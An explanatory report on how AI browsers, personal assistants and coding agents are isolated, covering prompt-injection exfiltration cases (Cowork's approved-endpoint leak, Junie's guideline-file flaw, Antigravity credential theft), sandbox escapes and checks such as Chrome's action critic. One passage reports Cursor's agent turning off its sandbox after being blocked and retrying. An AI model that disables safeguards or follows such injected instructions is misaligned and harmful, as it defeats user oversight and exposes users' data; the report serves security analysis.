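OpenAI had already sold agents, including Operator (January 2025) and ChatGPT agent (July 2025), that browsed on computers OpenAI hosted rather than in the user's own browser. The hosted browser starts with none of the user's cookies, so if a task needs an account, the user logs in to it in the hosted browser. Like other hosted agents, these agents can't access files on the user's own computer.

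Comet's missing separations would have mattered less in a hosted browser. Malicious text could still have misled the agent, but the agent could have reached only the accounts the user had logged in to there. This advantage shrinks as the user logs in to more accounts. An agent reading the user's mail on OpenAI's computer can forward a private message as easily as one on a laptop, and the same-origin policy doesn't prevent this in either case.

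This protection makes AI browsers less convenient. Trail of Bits recommends running an agent's tools in a separate browser instance, but concedes that this removes much of the appeal of AI browsers, because the agent can't use services where the user is already logged in. Asking the user to log in again restores some of this appeal but takes extra effort. OpenAI advertised the agent in Atlas as faster than its earlier one and more useful because it could work with the user's browsing context.

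OpenAI already had a way to keep an agent separate from its users' logins when it put the two together. It was selling a product that separated them, and then built one that could work with or without access to those logins. Perplexity's position is less clear, since Comet was its first browser.

### Chrome's agent features

Google described its protections for Chrome's agent before releasing it. It previewed the agent features in September 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *Google details security guardrails for Chrome’s new AI agents*), published a security design on December 8, and released the agent, named Auto Browse, in late January 2026.

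Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that a misled agent is especially dangerous in a local browser, where the user is already logged in to many sites. Google kept the agent there but tried to limit which sites it could use for each task. The agent may read from sites on one list, and it may read, click and type on sites on a second list. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted site, such as an advertisement, Chrome does not show that frame to the model.

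The browser enforces these lists, but a model helps to write them. When the agent wants to visit a new site, a second model decides whether the site is relevant to the user's task. This model does not see the content of web pages, so a malicious page can't insert instructions into its input directly. A related model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each action the agent proposes and can veto it. These are good precautions, but the boundary still depends on the model judging relevance correctly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google has not made clear how it determines relevance or how well the method resists malicious input.

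Other parts of the design use fixed rules. Chrome lets the agent open a web address written by the model only if the address is already known and public, because a made-up address can carry private data to an attacker. The agent needs the user's confirmation before it visits listed banking and medical sites or logs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before making purchases or sending messages.

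Google first released a simpler version, which kept only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Parker said this was because Google couldn't find the right balance without seeing how the limits affected real tasks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome could read frames from other sites, which the full design is meant to prevent, and the simpler release may explain why. Their simple test injection failed against Chrome, Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, but it failed because the models refused to follow it.

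Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule for the long term. An agent that has read nothing from the web could contact any site. After reading one site, it could contact only that site, and after reading two it could contact none, because nobody could tell which of them had influenced it. This would stop data from leaking between sites without relying on a model's judgment. It would also block Parker's example of a useful task, in which the agent collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Google's design allows that task but risks treating a malicious recipe page as relevant.

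### Brave's separate profile

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib proposed that browsers isolate agentic browsing from regular browsing, make the difference obvious to users, and prevent them from entering the agent's mode by accident. They also wanted browsers to treat page text as untrusted, check the model's proposed actions against the user's request, and require the user's involvement in sensitive steps such as sending email. In October, they again called for separating agentic from regular browsing.

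Brave competes with Perplexity, OpenAI and Google and benefits when people distrust other AI browsers, but its main findings hold up. Perplexity acknowledged the first vulnerability, and Trail of Bits and the University of Washington researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner later found the same kind of weakness. Trail of Bits also made the same recommendation about separation.

Brave's claim to have influenced its rivals is weaker. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI implemented several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Logged-out mode and the pauses on sensitive sites resemble those recommendations, but ChatGPT agent already worked without users' existing logins in July 2025, a month before Brave published anything on the subject.

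Brave followed its own advice when it released an experimental agent in December 2025, a date given in Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025). The agent runs in a new profile that shares no cookies, logins or cached data with the user's ordinary profile. The user has to start the agent deliberately, and its windows look different. A second model, which does not receive raw web pages, checks the agent's actions. To avoid approval fatigue, Brave chose not to ask for permission on each site.

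In May 2026 Brave extended early testing of its agent from its test version to all release channels, but users still had to turn it on in a page of experimental settings, so probably few people use it. The agent's profile starts without the user's logins. This protects everyone who uses the agent, but a user who logs in to a bank inside the profile gives up the protection for that account. Brave has not yet had to persuade a mass audience to accept such an agent, which is the hard part of its proposal.

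Of the browser agent vendors compared here, only Brave was known by late 2026 to always run its local agent in a separate profile. Google relied on limits within the user's own profile, and Perplexity's known hard barrier covered local files. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension that works in the user's existing browser and blocks some sensitive sites, such as banks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution against Claude for Chrome in particular because it can run its own code inside web pages.

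Microsoft and Mozilla had avoided much of the problem by giving their assistants less power. In the early 2026 tests, neither Copilot in Edge nor Firefox's AI mode could type into a web page, and Firefox's assistant received a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarize it. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI, by contrast, lists support for account logins and downloads among the improvements in Atlas's replacement, although it had called the block on downloads a safeguard when it launched Atlas.

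## How were personal and desktop assistants isolated at launch?

Personal assistants need access to their users' accounts, as AI browsers do, and usually to their files. In January 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work that ran inside a virtual machine. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released two months earlier, ran commands directly on its user's computer unless the user set up a sandbox. Microsoft gave the agents it was testing in Windows a separate account and left the feature off by default.

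### Why Cowork started in a virtual machine

Anthropic released Cowork on January 12, 2026, as a research preview for macOS. Only subscribers on its $100 and $200 monthly plans could use it at first, and those on the $20 plan got it four days later. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) described it as Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a sandbox that users don't need to understand or configure.

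Claude Code had launched with permission prompts because developers can read a command before approving it. Most office workers can't, so Anthropic decided that Cowork needed a boundary that was "absolute and always-on". Felix Rieseberg, who works on Cowork at Anthropic, said in Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer* that users either lack the skill to tell whether a script is safe or won't read it. He didn't want to ask a lawyer for permission to install Homebrew, which developers use to install other tools.

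The virtual machine also made the assistant more capable, because Claude could install Python or anything else it needed, even on an office computer whose user wasn't allowed to install software. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to include the isolation from the start. Developers had no such reason for most of the sandboxes they later added to coding agents.

In Cowork's first design, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, including the control loop that carries out the model's requests. Cowork shared only two folders with the virtual machine: the one the user had chosen and one containing Claude's own settings. Saved credentials stayed outside, in the computer's keychain. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, and a persuasive injection or a tired user can get that process to make an exception. Cowork's first design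 had no outside process that could make such exceptions.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that the team built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Rieseberg considers this figure incomplete because Anthropic had been building prototypes of this kind for a year and a half, and the team assembled Cowork from the best pieces, with Claude Code at the center. The virtual machine relied on a framework that Apple supplies with macOS. Strong isolation was evidently possible on a very short schedule when most of the parts already existed, though Cherny's figure does not show how long the virtual machine took.

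### What moved outside

Cowork originally ran everything in a virtual machine, so if the virtual machine failed to start, the user couldn't use Cowork at all. Anthropic moved the control loop onto the user's computer and kept code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still reply and help find the fault. Commands don't run while the virtual machine is down, which is a stricter default than Claude Code's.

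Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. It cited broken updates, connectors that had to work with other programs on the computer, and the difficulty of auditing connectors inside the virtual machine. It now treats local connectors like any other program a user might install, and company administrators can block them.

| Part of Cowork | First design (January 2026) | Later local design (by June 2026) | Cloud sessions (from July 2026) |
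|---|---|---|---|
| Control loop | In the virtual machine | On the user's computer | On Anthropic's servers |
| Commands and code | In the virtual machine | In the virtual machine | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Access to the user's files | Through shared folders | Through connected folders | Through the desktop app, in connected folders |
| Local connectors | In the virtual machine at first | On the user's computer | On the user's computer, through the desktop app |

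Anthropic wrote that moving the loop had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still limited which files and addresses Claude's code could reach. That is a fair argument about code, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Claude's own file tools and web fetches also run directly on the computer in the newer design, and the app's permission system restricts them. A bug in the file tools could now expose any file the user can open, rather than only the shared folders as before.

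Looking back over its products, Anthropic found that mature components such as the hypervisor had been dependable and that a component it had built itself had failed. Anthropic also built the app's permission system itself, which is a reason for concern, so "minimal" seems a little too favorable.

Cowork's web browsing also runs outside the virtual machine. The company Pluto Security found that Cowork browses through the user's ordinary Chrome, with its cookies and open sessions. Its browsing therefore has the same problem as AI browsers that share their users' logins.

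### Data leaving through an approved address

Willison (2026) reports in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security firm PromptArmor disclosed a leak in Cowork two days after the launch. Anthropic later wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". Cowork let code in the virtual machine connect only to a short list of addresses, including one for Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. The filter checked where data was going but not whose account would receive it, so a malicious file could get Claude to send the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account.

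Anthropic knew about the flaw before it launched Cowork. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that researchers found it in an earlier Claude product in October 2025, and that Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. PromptArmor said it went public because Anthropic had left users to manage the risk. Anthropic had advised them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

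Willison had objected on launch day that it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program. The advice also conflicts with Anthropic's reason for using a virtual machine, since a person who can't judge a command is unlikely to recognize an injection. Keeping sensitive files away from Cowork is more practical, but PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic was encouraging people to let Cowork organize their desktops.

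Anthropic responded quickly once the flaw was public. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that the company was updating the virtual machine by January 16. Anthropic added a proxy that forwards requests to its service only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. It also concluded that approving an address means approving everything anyone can do there. The leak occurred in Cowork's original design, so the later loosening did not cause it.

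### Access to the rest of the Mac

On July 23, 2026, Accomplish AI disclosed that an agent in a local Cowork session could escape the virtual machine and read and write files across the user's Mac, including saved credentials. It estimated that about 500,000 macOS users had been exposed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. Cowork shared far more of the Mac with the virtual machine than the folder the user connected, and it relied on limits inside the virtual machine to keep the agent away from the rest.

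This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the first design, in which the virtual machine could access only the shared folders on the computer. The wider sharing may have been there from the beginning, or it may have arrived with the redesign, in which case the redesign weakened security more than Anthropic acknowledged. Either way, Anthropic's case for moving the loop depended on the virtual machine's file limits, and those limits failed.

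Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not fix the flaw directly. The next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default, which avoided the problem. People who kept running it locally stayed exposed unless they tightened several system settings themselves, which few office workers could do.

Security was at most one reason for the move to the cloud. Anthropic had begun the move on July 7, more than two weeks before the disclosure. The new version was also more convenient, because users could start tasks from a phone and the tasks could continue after they closed their laptops, as Collab365's *Claude Cowork now runs on web and phone with remote sessions* (2026) describes.

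Each Claude Cowork cloud session gets its own temporary sandbox, and a proxy outside the sandbox controls its traffic. Credentials for connected services never enter the sandbox. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their own device before October 6, 2026 still run locally, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. While the desktop app is open, a cloud session can still use connected folders, local connectors and Chrome on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. Any local file that Claude opens this way goes to Anthropic's servers for processing.

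### OpenClaw's optional sandbox

OpenClaw runs continuously on its user's computer or server. The user sends it requests through apps such as Telegram or Slack, and it reads files, browses the web, sends messages and carries out scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that "Sandboxing is off by default." Commands run directly on the machine without permission prompts, so a new user has less protection than Claude Code's first users had.

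OpenClaw's sandbox was off by default in February 2026, and its maintainers had not changed that by September. Users who turn it on get fairly strict isolation. Tools run in a container with no network connection and no access to the agent's normal work folder. In February, users first had to build the container with a script, and installing a package inside it failed until they enabled network access. They could also choose a middle setting that sandboxed group chats but left their main conversation unrestricted. OpenClaw's documentation called the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary", but said it helps "when the model does something dumb".

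OpenClaw's maintainers designed it for one trusted person running a personal assistant. They call unrestricted commands "the chosen default for trusted personal-assistant setups". Some other defaults are restrictive. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a regular installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of acting on the message.

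Those defaults restrict who can give the assistant instructions. They don't help when a trusted user asks it to summarize a web page or an inbox and the model follows instructions it finds there. The maintainers' reasoning works for an enthusiast with a spare computer and nothing valuable on it, but it is much weaker for someone who connects OpenClaw to their email.

In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, Sophos security chief McKerchar argues that people can run OpenClaw safely only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data, and that even experienced companies would struggle to secure it and still get useful work from it. If that is right, turning the sandbox on by default would have protected users partly because OpenClaw would no longer have been useful enough for them to install.

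Many people installed OpenClaw anyway. United Nations University's *Multi-User OpenClaw* reports that by April 2026 the project had more GitHub stars than React, a popular tool for building websites, had gathered in a decade. Stars don't measure installations, but few open-source projects have drawn this much attention so quickly.

### Counting exposed installations

Security companies tried to count the OpenClaw installations reachable over the internet. McKerchar cited research that found over 30,000. The security company SecurityScorecard first counted 40,214 on 28,663 internet addresses, and the number was still rising, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The company reported 135,000 in February 2026. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 63,070 on March 31.

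longform.social, which compares the two companies' methods, considers both figures sound. Censys recognizes OpenClaw by details of how a server responds, such as its web headers and security certificates, and SecurityScorecard uses a similar approach with its own scanners. They scanned at different times, however, and did not count quite the same thing. The lower figure from March therefore doesn't prove that half of the installations had gone offline. It is safest to say that there were tens of thousands, and possibly well over 100,000 at the peak.

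SecurityScorecard attributed the exposure to widespread misconfiguration. It classed 63% of the installations it observed as vulnerable and linked 549 of them to earlier breach activity. Users weren't solely responsible, because OpenClaw's container images accept outside connections by default. The maintainers document this exception and tell users to pair it with authentication.

These counts don't measure how many people used OpenClaw without a sandbox. A scanner can't detect an assistant on an ordinary home computer, where the default would still let a malicious email reach every file the user can open. Strangers could also try to connect directly to the exposed installations.

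### Hardened versions of OpenClaw

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. When the agent attempts an outgoing connection that NemoClaw's rules don't allow, NemoClaw blocks it and asks the user about it. In April 2026 the approved services included Anthropic, GitHub, Telegram and a site for software packages, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026).

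NemoClaw's rules can be much narrower than a list of approved addresses. For example, they can allow only Git to contact GitHub, or let the agent read from a site but not upload to it. The agent also never receives the key for the AI model it uses. These limits address the weakness behind Cowork's January leak but can't remove it entirely. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* warns that every approved address is a possible route for stolen data.

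Approving each new website an assistant visits is tiresome, so NVIDIA offers a Personal tier in which any program in the sandbox can contact almost any address through the two standard web ports. File access is still limited, but the agent needs no further approval to send out any data it can read. NVIDIA recommends this tier only for trusted prompts and data, which are difficult to ensure while browsing the web.

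United Nations University instead put each user's copy of OpenClaw in a separate cloud workspace. A workspace can contact only approved services and holds only what its user puts there. The university did this without changing OpenClaw's code, so it can still install updates normally. Both projects show that OpenClaw can run with serious isolation, but neither protects people who install the standard version.

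### Microsoft's agents for Windows

Microsoft began testing agent features in Windows 11 in late 2025. Each agent worked under its own Windows account and in its own desktop session, so Windows could give it fewer permissions than the user had. This isolation is lighter than a virtual machine, but the operating system enforces it.

The setting was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. Microsoft warned that malicious text in a document or an app could override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. It advised people to understand these risks before turning the setting on.

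In the first test versions, turning the setting on could also give agents access to personal folders such as Documents, Downloads and Desktop, where many people keep files they would want to protect. Microsoft later required agents to ask for access to those folders. Leaving the feature off protected almost everyone during testing, but it postponed the harder decision about what agents should be able to access once ordinary people use the feature.

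### Isolation that the vendor changes and isolation left to users

Anthropic could change the isolation of every Cowork user at once. When it moved the control loop, people who had chosen Cowork for its sealed virtual machine got a less sealed one, and would have had to read technical documentation to find out. This power also let Anthropic close the January leak for everyone, but it meant that one flaw in July affected hundreds of thousands of people.

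OpenClaw's maintainers left sandboxing up to each user. A careful user could keep a strict sandbox indefinitely, and no company could loosen it to improve reliability. But the maintainers could not protect less careful users without changing the default, which they considered correct.

Cowork's users were still better off than OpenClaw's. The July flaw, which Accomplish AI reported as a vulnerability, gave Cowork's agent roughly the access to a Mac that OpenClaw's agent has by default, as OpenClaw's documentation states.

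## Which protections are most often missing or late?

Researchers who examined many agent products most often found that agents had few limits on where they could send data and placed too much trust in the files of any project they opened. No study measured how common each gap is across the market, so these may not be the most common gaps. Vendors knew about some gaps when they released their products, such as the lack of a sandbox on Windows. They seem to have overlooked others, such as safety checks that ran too late.

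### Four studies of agent products

The broadest survey is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), in which Staufer, Feng and colleagues recorded what the developers of 30 agents had made public by December 31, 2025. They found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for nine agents, mostly coding tools and browser agents. For seven of the 13 agents that automate business workflows, they found optional guardrails but no containment.

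The other 21 agents may still have had isolation, because Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the products. They wrote "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" only where they could confirm that a feature was absent. A company that hosts its agent could run every task in a virtual machine and never mention it. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments, so a developer's silence is weak evidence that its agent lacked isolation.

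Documentation can also make a product look safer than it is for most users. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight of the index's safety fields, but its sandbox was off by default.

The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months testing code editors with built-in agents and agents that plug into editors. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that this work, named IDEsaster, had found more than 30 vulnerabilities in products including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Zed. Every tool tested was vulnerable, and 24 of the vulnerabilities had CVE identifiers, the numbers used to list known vulnerabilities in a public catalog.

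Marzouk argues that vendors "effectively ignore the base software" when they plan for attacks. They assume that an editor's features are safe because they have existed for years, but those features were designed for a person to operate. For example, an editor acts on settings files in the project, and many of these products let the agent change project files without approval by default.

The security company Mindgard audited more than 15 coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Kiro. Its researcher Piotr Ryciak presented 37 vulnerabilities at a conference in March 2026, and Mindgard sorted them into 25 recurring patterns. According to Enyioha's *37 Vulnerabilities Exposed Across 15 AI IDEs*, all of them let an attacker run code, take data or get around a sandbox. Enyioha works on OpenCode, a coding agent on Mindgard's list of affected products.

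All three of these studies looked at products from the outside. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), by Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research, describes how the team attacked two unnamed proprietary systems in 2025 with access to the source code of at least one. One system was an assistant that diagnosed and fixed bugs reported on GitHub, and the other was a platform on which customers built their own chatbots.

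Both systems ran their agents in containers, but these confined very little. The GitHub assistant's container could reach internal storage that held copies of other projects. On the chatbot platform, data from one session stayed in the container's storage, where a later user might find it. A survey based on documents could have counted both systems as isolated.

### Egress control

Neither system that Eykholt and colleagues tested restricted outgoing connections, so once the testers controlled a container, they could connect it to their own server.

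Mindgard's catalog lists six channels through which a coding agent can leak data. Enyioha points out that closing one leaves five open, whereas a general control on outgoing traffic would block all six. However, that control doesn't stop leaks through the sites it exempts. Mindgard's *Vibe Check* (2026) warns that the default lists of approved sites in several editors include public services that attackers can use to collect stolen data. Anthropic's Cowork leaked files in January 2026 because of a similar weakness.

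By December 2025, researchers had shown that a malicious web page could trick Google Antigravity's agent into collecting credentials and sending them out through the agent's browser. A network limit on terminal commands would not have prevented this, because the browser is a separate tool.

### Trust in project files

Coding agents take instructions as well as settings from a project's files. JetBrains' agent Junie treated a project's guidelines file as additional instructions from the user, so a malicious project could get Junie to run commands without the approval it normally required. Mindgard reported the flaw on November 13, 2025, JetBrains fixed it by December 11, and Mindgard published its account, *From Project Guidance to Command Execution*, on May 18, 2026.

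Other tools asked whether the user trusted a project but did not apply the answer properly. Gemini CLI and Claude Code could both run a command from a project's settings before the question appeared. Claude Code also tied trust in a connector to the connector's name, so it did not ask again if someone later changed what the connector ran. Mindgard found nine ways in which trust could remain in effect after the thing the user had agreed to changed.

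Vendors disagree about whether that second problem is a flaw. Some issued CVE identifiers for it, while others treated the same behavior as a matter of convenience. Enyioha considers both positions defensible but thinks it unreasonable to expect developers to check every project update by hand.

 

Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, argues that agents are unusable in a project the user has not trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that the trust prompt therefore gives users no protection at all (Zorz, 2026, *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*). That is too strong, since the prompt can still make a careful developer pause before trusting an unfamiliar project. But his argument fits Anthropic's experience with users who stopped reading approval requests.

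### Connectors and plugins

Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied supported MCP connectors. In 2025, Codex CLI started the connectors listed in a project's settings without asking the user. Its sandbox covered the agent's commands but not the connectors, which ran with the user's full permissions.

A connector can also be malicious itself. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes a since-patched flaw in OpenCode that let such a connector execute code when developers on Windows and WSL began signing in to it.

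Browser extensions caused a similar problem for Claude Dispatch, a feature that let people send tasks from a phone or browser to the Claude app on their computer. On November 4, 2026, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that any extension able to control Claude's website could use Dispatch to run code on the computer running the Claude app, even from a different computer using the same Claude account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features share its design of letting a website direct an agent on the user's machine.

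### Built-in tools outside the command sandbox

A command sandbox can fail to cover a product's other tools, as Antigravity's strictest mode failed to cover its file-search tool. In July 2026, researchers reported a related problem in four sandboxed coding agents. The agents stayed inside their sandboxes, but trusted programs outside acted on files the agents had written (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*).

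Many coding tools also have a built-in browser, which the agent uses to preview a web app or read documentation. On October 29, 2026, Forever Security published flaws in the browsers of five products: Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's code editor VS Code. Ordinary browsers treat every page as hostile, but Zorz explains that each vendor had loosened the rules so its AI could preview a local project or read an open tab.

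In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a single local file opened in the browser could read the rest of the disk. VS Code and Claude Desktop limited local pages to the project folder, but the limit didn't cover some of the code a page can start. Codex had no folder limit. Cursor's sandbox blocked the researchers' test command, but the agent then turned off the sandbox and tried again. Cursor and Copilot had fixes by publication, but Codex and VS Code did not.

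### Outdated components

Cursor and Windsurf are modified copies of VS Code. All three run on Electron, a desktop app framework that includes Chromium, so they need regular updates to receive Chromium's security fixes. Researchers at OX Security found that the latest versions of Cursor and Windsurf still had at least 94 known flaws that newer Chromium releases had fixed, according to BeyondMachines' *Security researchers report critical security flaws in Cursor and Windsurf IDEs*. The researchers notified both companies on October 12, 2025.

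OX tested one of these flaws, which Google had fixed in Chrome on July 15. The test crashed the latest versions of Cursor and Windsurf and old versions of VS Code, but not the current VS Code. Microsoft had therefore already passed on the fix, and Cursor and Windsurf were responsible for the remaining delay. OX argues that an attacker could also use the flaw to run code, which is plausible, but it did not demonstrate this or test the other 93 flaws.

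### Weaker protection on Windows

Windows users have often had less protection than others: Codex had no Windows sandbox until late 2025, and several rivals still rely on WSL.

Checks on individual commands can also be weaker on Windows. *BadVibes*, a 2026 Black Hat Asia presentation, describes a gap in how Gemini CLI checked commands for PowerShell, the Windows command shell. The check recognized ordinary commands but missed code written in another form that PowerShell also runs.

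### Attention and weakness

The same few products appear in nearly all of these studies. Researchers have good reason to start with products like Cursor or Claude Code, because a flaw in one of them interests more people than a flaw in an obscure tool. Companies that invite reports probably also receive more of them, and Staufer and colleagues found a vulnerability reporting program for only 18 of their 30 agents. They found known incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30. Some of the other 22 may be safer, but others may not have been examined by any researcher.

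Counts of CVE identifiers are even less reliable for comparing products. The Black Hat presentation lists four findings for Claude Code, with two identifiers. It lists four findings for Kiro and three for Cursor, with no identifiers for either. Going by identifiers alone, Claude Code would seem the weakest of the three. Adding Marzouk's total to Mindgard's could also count some flaws twice, because both tested Cursor and Kiro.

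Many of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against these problems. In *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that its report is partly advertising, but finds the technical details well documented.

The IBM tests are a useful check on these biases. Eykholt and colleagues did not name the two systems they tested, so they gained no publicity from attacking a famous product, yet they still found open networks, weak containers and too much reliance on user approval. The sample is small, but the results make it unlikely that these gaps only reflect where researchers chose to look.

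### Deferred or overlooked?

In the clearest cases of deferral, the vendor knew about a gap and released the product anyway. OpenAI's engineers knew Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Anthropic had acknowledged the weakness behind Cowork's January leak before it launched Cowork. The chatbot platform's developers imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before deploying their chatbots.

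Sandboxing for local connectors is harder to classify as missing or late. Anthropic and Zed know that their sandboxes do not cover these connectors, but they may have no plan to change that, because a strict sandbox would stop many connectors from working.

Late trust checks seem to be oversights. Google and Anthropic had already built the trust prompt, and they gained nothing by showing it after a project's commands had run. JetBrains fixed Junie's flaw in four weeks, which suggests the repair was not especially difficult. Marzouk also describes an oversight, in which vendors had not considered what an agent could do with an editor's older features.

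The developers of the GitHub assistant considered security but relied on assumptions that no longer held. They told Eykholt and colleagues that a user who tagged a bug report for the assistant was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". They also assumed that their cloud systems were secure enough because those systems had already hosted ordinary applications, which did not write and run new code in response to text from strangers.

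Vendors deliberately loosened the rules for their built-in browsers, but the gaps in the folder limits in VS Code and Claude Desktop were probably an oversight. Microsoft and Anthropic seem to have believed that these limits contained the risk. It is unclear whether OpenAI considered a folder limit for Codex and decided against it.

The old Chromium versions are also hard to classify. The missing fixes were public, so Cursor and Windsurf could have known about them, but nothing published shows whether they had decided to wait. Cursor, at least, was making a choice after OX's report in October 2025, because it replied that the demonstrated crash was out of scope. It is uncertain whether the 21 agents without documented isolation in the AI Agent Index have a gap at all.

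## What does isolation cost the people who use agents?

Isolation blocks things that people need for their work, so a vendor that turns it on for everyone risks users turning it off again or moving to a rival. This risk, rather than deadlines, may explain weak defaults. If so, another six months before launch would not have produced stronger ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

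### What stops working

After Cursor made its sandbox the default on macOS, users reported problems on the company's forum. In the thread *Agents not able to connect to the internet anymore*, a developer's agent could no longer run tests that used a database on the same Mac, although the developer could still run them by hand. The developer eventually found the setting and switched the sandbox off, but objected to Cursor "forcing me into" a new default. When another user couldn't find the setting, someone recommended a mode called Run Everything. That mode removes both the sandbox and the approval step, so anyone who followed the advice could end up less protected than before the sandbox existed.

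Sandboxing can also make downloads fail. In the thread *Sandbox Network access* (2026), an agent could not build a website because it could not download two fonts from Google's servers. Cursor's staff suggested a mode that asks before each command and said the sandbox would stay on. But in another thread, *In the Cursor IDE and CLI, when the agent tries to run*, staff wrote that switching to this mode "fully disables the sandbox". Given these conflicting answers, users can hardly be expected to know how much protection they have left.

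Some of the trouble comes from poor design rather than isolation itself. In the thread *Sandbox mode makes using cursor annoying*, one user described how the sandbox blocked a command to upload code to GitHub even after they had approved it. The user had begun adding rules in Cursor that told the agent not to use the sandbox. Staff agreed that the agent should retry an approved command with the permissions it needs. In the meantime, they suggested an older terminal tool without the sandbox, which the user called "just perfect for me".

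Stronger forms of isolation also cause problems with local servers. Web developers usually run an unfinished site on their own computer and open it at an address that means "this machine". Inside a virtual machine, that address means the virtual machine. To reach a server on the real computer, Docker tells users of its sandbox to open a different address and add a network rule for each port, the number that identifies a particular server. Docker's *Cursor*, a guide to running Cursor's agent in that sandbox, also has the user set up a login for the agent.

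Karo (2026), in *The Exact Prompt to Fix "My AI Tool Can't Access My Localhost"*, offers three options to users whose agent can't reach their local server: open a tunnel to the server, run the whole project inside the sandbox, or put it at a temporary public address. The tunnel and the public address can make an unfinished project reachable from the internet, a risk users take on because the agent is isolated.

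In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) tested four sandboxes that run coding agents in small virtual machines on a Mac. None could reuse a Claude login already on the developer's computer. Prasakis built SideKernel to remove such annoyances, but it runs Linux, so an agent inside it can't test an app made for the Mac.

Antigravity's sandbox blocked access to packages that users had already installed in their projects. In the thread *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, one user said they repeatedly had to run tests by hand and paste the results back to the agent. Another said the agent could still read the blocked files directly. If so, the restriction disrupted users' work while protecting very little.

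Many companies install security software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. Companies evaluating Claude Cowork complained that this software showed Cowork's virtual machine as a single program, without the activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this does not replace live monitoring. A virtual machine also has to boot before it can run anything.

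Forum threads show the kinds of trouble isolation causes, but not how often. People rarely post to say that their sandbox worked, and they sometimes blame it for faults it didn't cause. Cursor's staff traced one supposed sandbox failure to a Windows bug that hid the output of commands (*AI agent is sandboxed, cannot run tests or work with GitHub*), and thought a missing macOS permission probably caused another. A customer who had trouble with Antigravity's sandboxed mode said they were moving to Claude, but the agent had kept misbehaving with the sandbox off, so the case is weak evidence that isolation drives customers to rivals.

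### Who uses a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis ran an informal online survey about sandboxes. Of the 68 respondents who used coding agents, 38.2% ran them in a sandbox, 10.3% had stopped doing so, and 51.5% had never used one.

Six of the seven people who had stopped using a sandbox said the security benefit was not worth the effort, which fits the friction explanation well. Among the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with networking or local servers, eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Only four complained about speed. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

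Friction explains much less about the 35 people who had never used a sandbox. They could choose more than one reason, and 60% said they had never considered using one, while 31.4% said they knew of no good options. Only 25.7% thought the benefit was not worth the effort, and 11.4% had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult.

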